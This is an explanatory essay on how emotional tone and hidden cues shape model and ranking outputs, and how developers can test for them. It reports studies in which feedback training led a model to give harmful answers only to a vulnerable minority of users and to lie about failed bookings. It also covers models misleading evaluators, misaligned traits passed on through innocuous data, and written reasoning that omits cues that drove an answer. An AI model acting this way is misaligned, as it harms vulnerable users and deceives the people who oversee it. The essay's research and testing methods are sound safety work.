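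The researchers simulated four kinds of conversation, in which users discussed a personal problem as if with a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful, or raised a political question. At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers in some way. Within a few training cycles, the model began to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

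Not everyone who confides in a chatbot would reward it for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful answers and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

Suppose that 98% of users are ordinary and give 1 point for a sound answer and 0 for a harmful one, while the other 2% are gameable and do the opposite. A model that always answers soundly averages 0.98, and one that always answers harmfully averages 0.02. Only a model that tells the two groups apart can reach 1.00. That gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it.

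The cue was in the background information that the model received about each user. Another language model had written these backgrounds, with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot therapist, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. To illustrate the effect, the researchers gave a trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, and it gave a harmful answer to one and a sound answer to the other. The wording of the cue mattered little, since the model still learned to target gameable users when their backgrounds did not call them gullible.

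However, over-dependence is not an emotion, and a real chatbot has no written character sketch of its user. It would have to infer vulnerability from what people say and how they say it. Language models readily represent a writer's mood, so I expect distress to serve as such a cue, but this experiment did not test that.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of it. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the therapy and political conversations the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the screen. In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking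 instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training, and when 2% of users were gameable, they were the same as the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still gave harmful therapy answers.

An obvious objection to the study by Williams and colleagues is that it involved no real people. They reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad answers, which is hard to dispute. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The model had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only what worked on people in general. A user's own feedback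 is linked to that user's messages and history, which makes targeting possible. The GPT-4o update later made a deployed product more agreeable, but OpenAI described a general change in behaviour. If the change had affected only 2% of users, the company would have been much less likely to notice it over a weekend.

### Anger in a ranked feed

There is evidence from real social media users. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then judged all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order. The researchers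 preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more hostility towards the reader's political out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations. (The unit is the spread of the ratings in the chronological feed.) The differences in anger were larger:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
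| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where people said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because they thought good feelings bring people back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later experiment, where engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it.

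Asking people what they want does not remove feelings from the signal either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, anger fell and happiness rose. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side.

The audit shows that the ranking as a whole favours angry tweets, beyond what users chose by following certain accounts. It can't show that the ranker detects anger, because the feed would be the same whether the ranker represents the tone of a tweet or has learned that certain authors, who happen to be angry, attract replies.

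Epstein and colleagues compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with the values that the ranking amplified (−0.15). Replies are a plausible cause of the negative correlation. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, but they have a heavy weight in the ranking formula. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and they measured values rather than emotions.

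If hostility keeps people engaged, removing it should reduce their engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or partisan hostility and flagged those with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

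Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Participants reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling and felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, both on 100-point scales. Adding hostile posts had roughly the opposite effects. The number of daily sessions hardly changed. It was 1.49 with less hostility, against 1.53 in the control group, and 1.53 with more hostility, against 1.65 in its control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in time spent, likes or reposts.

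That null result needs a qualification. In the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. In a longer experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and time spent also fell, as did advertising impressions (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

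The effect may also depend on the platform and on what replaces the hostile posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used either the normal feed or one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, reliable news or material that both parties might value. On average, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

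Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking political posts higher can't fully explain why the ranker also promotes anger, however, because Milli and colleagues found the largest difference in anger when they compared political tweets only with other political tweets. Selection also complicates the comparison between hostile and moderate posts. A post reaches the feed because the ranker predicts that people will react to it, so the moderate posts that get there may have something else in their favour, such as a popular author. Comparing them with hostile posts in the same feed can therefore hide an advantage that hostility had in the ranking.

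These reranking experiments changed the output of the platform's ranker before it reached the screen, but did not change the ranker itself. They therefore measure how hostile posts affect people and provide little evidence about what the ranker has learned. More relevant evidence comes from ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), which appears to describe the six-week experiment. It notes that the platform kept trying to show the same amount of toxic content to people whose browsers were hiding it. The ranker evidently kept selecting toxic posts without needing these people's recent reactions to them. It may have relied on their older behaviour, or on what it had learned from other users.

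## Why do developers often not know what a model responds to?

Developers can fail to detect that a model relies on tone whether they score it on test data, compare it with other models, look at its internal units, read its training data, or ask it to explain its output.

### The same correlations in the test data

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data before training. The company's test letters then come from the same years and staff as its training letters, so the classifier that always followed tone would score 95% on them too.

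Something similar happened in research on depression screening. A widely used dataset called DAIC-WOZ contains interviews with 189 people, conducted by Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Ellie had 191 fixed prompts, including questions, sympathetic remarks and noises such as "uh huh". The participants' answers to a short depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, supplied the labels. Several teams reported high scores for models given both sides of the conversation, and argued that Ellie's questions provided useful context for the answers.

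In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the dataset, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected another reason. They used a Longformer, which is a relative of BERT for long documents, and a graph network that links interviews to the words in them. They trained each model twice, once on the participants' words alone and once on Ellie's alone. They measured F1, which combines the share of depressed people a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and averaged this score with the equivalent score for people without depression. A perfect score is 1.

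Both models scored higher when they classified participants from Ellie's words alone than from the participants' own words. The Longformer scored 0.84 with Ellie's words and 0.72 with the participants', and the graph network scored 0.88 and 0.85.

The graph network assigns every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so Burdisso and colleagues could see where the words it linked to depression occurred. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech but concentrated in one stretch of Ellie's, after the halfway point, where she asked about past mental health problems. A Longformer scored 0.84 when trained only on the second half of her lines and 0.60 when trained only on the first. In one interview the graph network relied on four of her questions, and "have you been diagnosed with depression" was not among them. Ellie could ask anyone that question, but she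 asked more after a "yes". The person controlling her had heard the answer and chosen the next question accordingly, so her follow-up questions revealed the answer, much as Hans's questioner did.

Testing the model on new interviews from the same collection could not expose this, because Ellie behaved the same way in those. Removing the interviewees' turns could, since a model that detects depression from how people talk should fail when it receives nothing they said. Here the model used a cue with no emotional content instead of the signs of low mood that the developers wanted it to use. An ordinary test would be just as likely to miss the reverse error, such as a model responding to emotional tone when its developers want it to detect a dangerous fault.

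*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on two more datasets. In E-DAIC, an extension of the first dataset, a program runs Ellie without a human operator. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italians, 64 of whom had a clinician's diagnosis of depression. The table gives F1 on the data that the researchers used to choose between versions of each model.

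| Dataset | Longformer, participant only | Longformer, interviewer only | Graph network, participant only | Graph network, interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The DAIC-WOZ figures come from only 35 people and are not very stable. On the same 35 people, the interviewer-only Longformer had scored 0.84 in 2024. Results on separate test sets were also mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, the Longformer did better with the participants' words (0.68 against 0.53), while the graph network did slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, the Longformer scored 0.56 from the interviewer's words and 0.40 from the participants'. A model can evidently predict the diagnosis from the interviewer's questions, but only in ANDROIDS are they clearly more predictive than the participants'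 own words.

Most of this advantage probably comes from training on labelled interviews. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 language models rate 189 such interviews without training on them. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who screened positive for depression than to a random person who didn't. When the models were given only the interviewer's speech, their median AUC was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

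Developers who remove the interviewer's side of the conversation may still not know what a model has learned from the participant's side. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) compared passages from the same E-DAIC participants, some with a lot of talk about symptoms and some without. A model that used only the participants' words estimated a probability of depression 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the estimate from a model that used the sound of the voice hardly changed. The exact size of the difference depends on how another language model sorted the passages. Ishikawa and Duke point out that talk about symptoms is a legitimate clinical sign, but test scores may not distinguish a model that detects this topic from one that has learned how depressed people speak.

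The same audit tested published models on data from other sources. A text model for Chinese interviews scored about 0.95 on its own dataset, CMDC. Its F1 fell to 0.265 on another Chinese dataset, MODMA, and to between 0.127 and 0.446 on a third, PDCH, depending on how strictly the researchers defined depression. Part of the drop came from a badly placed cut-off, since the model still ranked people somewhat better than chance on MODMA (an AUC of 0.672). On PDCH, however, its ranking was worse than chance under the two stricter definitions of depression. Different recording conditions and patients could also explain some of the drop, so poor results on new data suggest that a model may use shortcuts but don't show what they are.

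### Equal scores, different cues

Suppose the complaints company tests two classifiers on 1,000 letters. In 900 of them, tone and content point to the same answer, which both classifiers give and which is right 870 times. In the other 100, tone and content point to different answers, and each is right 50 times. One classifier follows tone in these letters and the other follows content, so both score 92%. The company can't tell from the scores which classifier follows tone, although the two give opposite answers to every calm letter about a serious fault.

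*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that nothing in the procedure then determines which of these models the developer gets. The choice may depend on the random seed, a number that sets both the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

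The researchers trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in this seed. All fifty did almost equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy on blurred or pixelated images varied far more. In models that predict kidney injury from health records, the seed affected how much they relied on physiological signals and how much on operational ones, which reflect how the hospital is run. In language models built on BERT, it affected how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. These experiments did not involve emotional cues, but if an arbitrary seed can affect how much a model relies on gender, it could probably also affect how much a model relies on anger.

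Lin's study shows that models of similar accuracy can classify the same people very differently. He created 880 raters by combining the 11 language models with different instructions and scoring methods. Of these, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70, and two of them picked at random disagreed about 40% of the participants. The typical versions of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80.

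Most of this disagreement came from raters using different thresholds for selecting people. When Lin made every rater select the same number of people, disagreement among the more accurate raters fell to 18%. The rest might come from raters responding to different cues or from details of formatting. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed about a fifth of the decisions.

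Even when models agree, they may be responding to different cues. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that reach the same decision about the same input from different features. It uses attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, to compare these models, but warns that even a clear difference between attributions doesn't prove that the models work differently.

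A developer could train several models and refuse to decide cases where they disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduces conflicting predictions in medicine and improves accuracy. The method would not help the company much if all its classifiers had learned to follow tone.

Picking the model with the best score doesn't avoid the problem, and that score may be due to luck. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC. The configuration that did best in cross-validation, where each part of the development data serves in turn as the test, ranked twentieth on the official test set of 56 people. The configuration that did best on that test set had ranked forty-first in cross-validation.

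### Concepts that share units

A developer who looks inside the network for a unit that responds to anger may not find one that responds to anger alone. Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment in reviews, but such a clear match is unusual. Many units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. The same unit might become active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script.

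A common explanation is superposition, an idea that researchers at Anthropic developed in 2022. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across multiple units and the patterns overlap. For example, a network with two units can represent anger, gas leaks and refunds in a letter as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When a letter contains more than one of these, the network can add their directions together.

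| Letter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, about neither | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Calm, about a gas leak | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Calm, about a refund | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| Angry, about a gas leak | −0.26 | 0.97 |

Unit 1 is not a reliable anger detector, because it is positive for the calm letter about a refund and negative for the angry one about gas. Unit 2 isn't either, because it is positive for the calm letter about gas. But the sum 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 separates the angry letters from the calm ones. It is about 1 for the first letter, 0.5 for the angry letter about gas, and −0.5 for the two calm ones.

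Because the concepts overlap, the signal for anger is only half as strong when the letter also mentions gas. A letter that contains all three concepts gives zero on both units, just like a letter that contains none. This interference matters little if the concepts rarely occur together. Real networks have thousands of units, so they can represent far more concepts with less interference.

To find the right sum, a developer has to suspect anger in the first place and collect angry and calm letters to compare. A list of the units that were most active for urgent letters would not suggest it. (Sparse autoencoders try to separate the overlapping concepts without knowing in advance what they are.)

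Some researchers doubt that superposition is the right explanation. The interpretability company Goodfire argued in a 2026 article that the concepts in one unit seem unrelated but actually developed step by step from a common origin. If so, individual units may be easier to understand than superposition implies.

### Training data that look harmless

Reading the training data is sensible, but the cue may not be visible in any single example. DAIC-WOZ had over a thousand citations before Burdisso and colleagues reported the problem with Ellie's questions. Each question is reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many interviews.

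Even a careful comparison of the examples might sometimes not help. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. One model, the teacher, was told that it loved owls and then produced sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that referred to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. Although the student was never told that it loved owls, it chose them as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Other training had made some teachers broadly misaligned, meaning that they behaved in harmful ways, and they also passed this on through numbers.

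In the original experiments, preferences transferred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, which suggests a cause. The instruction shifts the teacher's computations slightly, and the shift leaves faint traces in the numbers it chooses. A student with the same initial weights can reproduce these traces by making a similar shift in its own computations, which also changes its preferences. Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a theoretical analysis.

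Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of numbers. The teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano told to love dolphins, paraphrased sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the remaining paraphrases raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The effect was almost as large, 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. Results for eagles were similar, but the effects for wolves and elephants were small, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

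Later work has changed the picture of when this happens:

- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually also when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing.
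- Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the cause is broader. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened the effect, and so did more data. Developers often use such methods to prevent unexpected changes in a model.
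- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That is still far more often than chance would produce.

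Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, and in one family of small models this preserved 40–92% of the effect. A statistician could have noticed that some numbers were unusually common, but could not have known that this indicated a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore examines the model rather than the data, and reports that comparing its activations before and after training can reveal the new behaviour.

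These studies mostly concern favourite animals, so it is unclear whether a habit such as giving in to angry customers would spread in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closer to emotion by comparing teachers that loved a topic with teachers that hated it. Students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's topic in both cases, but their written answers differed. When the topic was the colour crimson, 65% of answers from students of a loving teacher named it as the favourite, against 3% from students of a hating one. The topic and the feeling about it may therefore spread to different degrees, depending on whether one measures image representations or written answers.

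The complaints company runs this risk if it uses a language model to write extra training letters or to mark old ones. Someone could check every letter and find nothing wrong.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to check what a language model responds to is to ask it to explain its decisions. But the explanation is also generated text, and training does not ensure that it matches the computation behind the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

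Another Anthropic study from the same year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out a cue that affected their answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Both models are now old, and none of the hints was emotional, so the percentages may not apply to a current model reading an angry letter.

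A 2026 study by Feng and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though it did not measure written reasoning. When asked to name a favourite animal in one word, many of the student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name. Yet the same students kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests, such as telling a short story. Direct questions alone could therefore miss most of what the students had learned.

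A detailed breakdown can be as misleading as a short answer. Most of Lin's raters scored eight symptoms and added them up, so the symptom scores look like reasons for the total. These scores were usually consistent with one another, but across raters, consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). Lin notes that a model can base all its symptom scores on one overall impression, which makes them consistent even if the impression is wrong.

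A complaint classifier that explains its scores might likewise cite the smell of gas in one letter and the misspelled name in another, but never mention the capitals, even if they affected both scores. The researchers in the hint study knew the reasoning was incomplete only because they had also asked each question without the hint and seen the answer change.

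## How can one test whether emotional tone changes a model's output?

The complaints company can test for tone much as the hint study tested for hints. It gives its classifier a calm letter and an angry version of the same letter, then checks whether the urgency score changes. This is a paired input test, which compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the property under test. Like removing one speaker's turns from the depression interviews, it requires no access to the model's activations. The hard part is writing two letters that differ only in tone.

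### Testing the complaint classifier

Suppose the company picks 400 calm letters at random. (All the company's numbers here are invented.) It lists the facts in each letter, such as the smell of gas, when the smell started and what the customer wants. Someone then rewrites each letter in an angry tone, keeping every fact and adding none. "My heater smells of gas" can become "I am sick of this, my heater smells of gas!" but not "My heater reeks of gas", because a stronger smell suggests a bigger leak.

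Next, people who haven't seen the original read the angry version and list its facts. The company repairs or discards any pair whose lists don't match. This step catches many faulty pairs. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, had a language model rewrite 400 test questions in a frustrated tone and told it to preserve every number and answer option. An automatic check then rejected 47 of the rewrites because something was missing, such as an answer option.

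The company also needs a calm paraphrase of every letter, by the same writer. A network may react to any change of wording, and without the paraphrases the company would attribute the entire reaction to anger.

If the classifier always gives the same letter the same score, one run per version is enough. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they need several runs per version. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about medical treatments and supplied the same trial summaries each time. A model's two answers to the same positively worded question agreed on what the evidence showed 76.2% of the time. Agreement was 72.0% when one question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). Someone who ran only the second comparison would have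 attributed all of the 28% disagreement to the wording, which added only about 4 percentage points. Tests of emotional tone have the same problem, although positive and negative framing is not the same as emotion.

Suppose the company gets these results, with urgency scored from 0 to 100:

| Version | Mean score | Letters that became urgent | Letters that stopped being urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | – | – |
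| Calm paraphrase | 42 | 13 | 11 |
| Angry rewrite | 53 | 48 | 12 |

For each letter, the company subtracts the score of the calm paraphrase from the score of the angry rewrite. The 400 differences average 11 points. If their standard deviation is 22, the standard error of the average is 22/√400 = 1.1. The 95% confidence interval is then 11 ± 1.96 × 1.1, or about 8.8 to 13.2, so anger clearly raises the score.

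Pairing makes the estimate more precise. A letter about a gas leak tends to score higher than one about a misspelled name in either tone, and subtracting the scores within each pair removes that difference. If scores vary between letters with a standard deviation of 30, comparing 400 angry letters with 400 unrelated calm ones would give a standard error of 30 × √(2/400) = 2.1, almost twice that of the paired comparison.

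Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The angry rewrite changed 60 decisions, or 15%, compared with 24, or 6%, for the paraphrase. If the angry rewrite had moved 30 letters into the urgent category and 30 out of it, the share of urgent letters would have stayed the same. The company should therefore report both the average difference and the number of changed decisions.

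### The triage benchmark

Medical triage is harder to test because a patient's tone can be difficult to separate from the symptoms. Gourabathina and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advice changed with a patient's manner of writing. They started with 1,954 cases and produced up to five versions of each, for a total of 6,232 scenarios. Five models gave 226,191 responses, and ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations on a subset of the cases. Three physicians reviewed each scenario in that subset, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the physicians' majority view on the original version as the correct answer for all versions.

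Only two of the four sources contained messages from patients, so GPT-4o changed the tone of just those two. One was the Reddit forum AskDocs, and the other was a set of patient questions about cancer cases written by GPT-4. GPT-4o added words such as "really" and "very" for the "colourful" tone, and hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" for the "uncertain" tone, with at most one or two per sentence. The changes were small. For example, one patient's "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

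GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the individual physicians' average of 90.5%. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, scored 74.2% on them but never lost more than 3.6 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5-32B under colourful wording.

The study had no calm paraphrases, but it included versions that swapped the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender matters medically. These versions also change a few words and should not change the right answer, so they can serve as a rough substitute. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the Reddit posts.

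| | Original | Gender swapped | Uncertain tone | Colourful tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o lost 4.7 points more with colourful wording than with a gender swap. For Qwen the gap was only 1.2 points, and Llama and DeepSeek did worse with the gender swap. Much of the apparent sensitivity to tone on these posts may therefore be sensitivity to any edit. On the 58 cancer cases, however, Qwen and GPT-4o lost more than twice as many points with colourful wording as with the gender swap (19.6 against 8.6 for Qwen, and 10.3 against 4.8 for GPT-4o). A gender swap is an imperfect baseline because gender may also bias a model, but the comparison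 suggests that the headline figures overstate the effect of tone.

The physicians' scores fell too, partly because the study set the correct answer by a majority vote that included the physicians who judged the original case. Their own votes made them more likely to match that answer than the physicians who judged the rewrites.

A more serious objection is that the rewrites may have changed the medical content. One patient wrote of "difficulty swallowing", which became "some difficulty swallowing" in the uncertain version. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and a test, although a majority of the physicians still wanted both. The models may have reacted to the hesitant tone, but "some difficulty" arguably also describes a milder symptom.

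Gourabathina and colleagues respond by examining the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. The overall losses on this subset are averaged across changes of tone and gender, but the researchers also give a few figures for tone alone. On whether the patient should see a clinician, GPT-4o fell from 96.0% to 86.6% under uncertain wording. On whether the patient could manage at home, Qwen fell from 78.5% to 67.1% under colourful wording. Changes large enough to sway the physicians therefore can't explain the whole effect. But a majority of three is a coarse measure, because a case still counts as unchanged if the rewrite turned a unanimous vote into a split one.

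The researchers also acknowledge that a language model produced the tones, that real patients vary in many other ways, and that yes-or-no decisions leave out much of clinical judgement. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the effect size may be quite different in current models.

The benchmark grew out of a smaller study with cruder rewrites. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had a small Llama model add exclamations such as "wow" and "woah" to patients' messages. They collected judgements on 800 clinical texts from 36 medical students and four models, including GPT-4. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so their average recommendations could not change much. The researchers therefore used mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original predicts the decision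 on the rewrite. The students scored higher, and the researchers took this as a sign that the students' decisions were more stable. However, a model that answers "no" to every case is perfectly stable and has a mutual information of zero. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how rarely their answers varied from case to case.

### Why emotional prefixes have smaller effects

One can put an emotional sentence in front of a question and leave the question itself unchanged. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, did this for six emotions on six sets of questions, with subjects ranging from school arithmetic to medicine. A question about saving for a holiday might begin with "I feel like crying over this mess." The three models they tested, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, mostly answered about as accurately as they did without the added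 sentence. Stronger wording ("I am extremely angry") made little extra difference on the medical questions, and using sentences written by people also made little difference.

Results varied most on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, though no emotion consistently helped or hurt. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices did better than the average of the six fixed emotions. They take this as evidence that small gains and losses cancel out in the averages. That may be so, but using the single best emotion for each set of questions would also beat the average.

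Other prefixes have had larger effects. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put polite, rude, flattering or threatening sentences before 570 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 82.4% correctly with no prefix and 71.2% after threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9% to 60.5% after flattery. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest after threats, with 90.7% compared to 89.4% without a prefix.

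That last difference comes to between seven and eight questions. Dobariya and Kumar give it a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 points, based on ten runs of the same 570 questions. The interval shows that the difference recurs from run to run on those questions, but not how large it would be on others, because repeating a test doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. Both prefix studies also compared emotional sentences with no sentence, so an equally long but unemotional sentence might have had some of the same effect.

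Tone can change more than an answer's accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers were 35.2% longer after rude prompts than after neutral ones.

Most prefixes had little effect, while the triage rewrites appeared to have a large one. One plausible reason is that rewriting a question can change its facts, whereas adding a prefix leaves them intact. In an additional experiment on arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues found that emotional prefixes changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.5 points, while paraphrasing the problem for each emotion lowered it by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. The paraphrases for surprise lowered accuracy the most in all four models. Surprise may be especially distracting, but it seems more likely that some of those paraphrases garbled the problem.

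The effect of emotional tone probably also depends on the kind of decision. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, however upset the person asking is. Whether a patient should see a doctor is often a borderline judgement, so a slight change in how serious the symptoms sound can reverse it. Real distress may also be relevant to that judgement.

Luo and colleagues' November 2026 results fit both explanations. They rewrote whole questions in frustrated words, discarded the rewrites that had lost information, and played the questions aloud in a neutral voice to eight models that accept speech. A program could check the answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash became 0.6 points less accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro became 1.0 point more accurate, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 3.9 points. Rewriting a question in an emotional tone therefore need not reduce accuracy much. To find out which explanation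 is right, someone would have to test prefixes, checked rewrites and calm paraphrases on the same triage cases with the same models.

In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) measured whether GPT-4's answers were positive, neutral or negative. He wrote 52 questions in three versions each. After negative prompts, 53.8% of the answers were neutral, 34.6% positive and 11.5% negative. He calls this an "emotional rebound", in which the model counters a user's negativity with reassurance.

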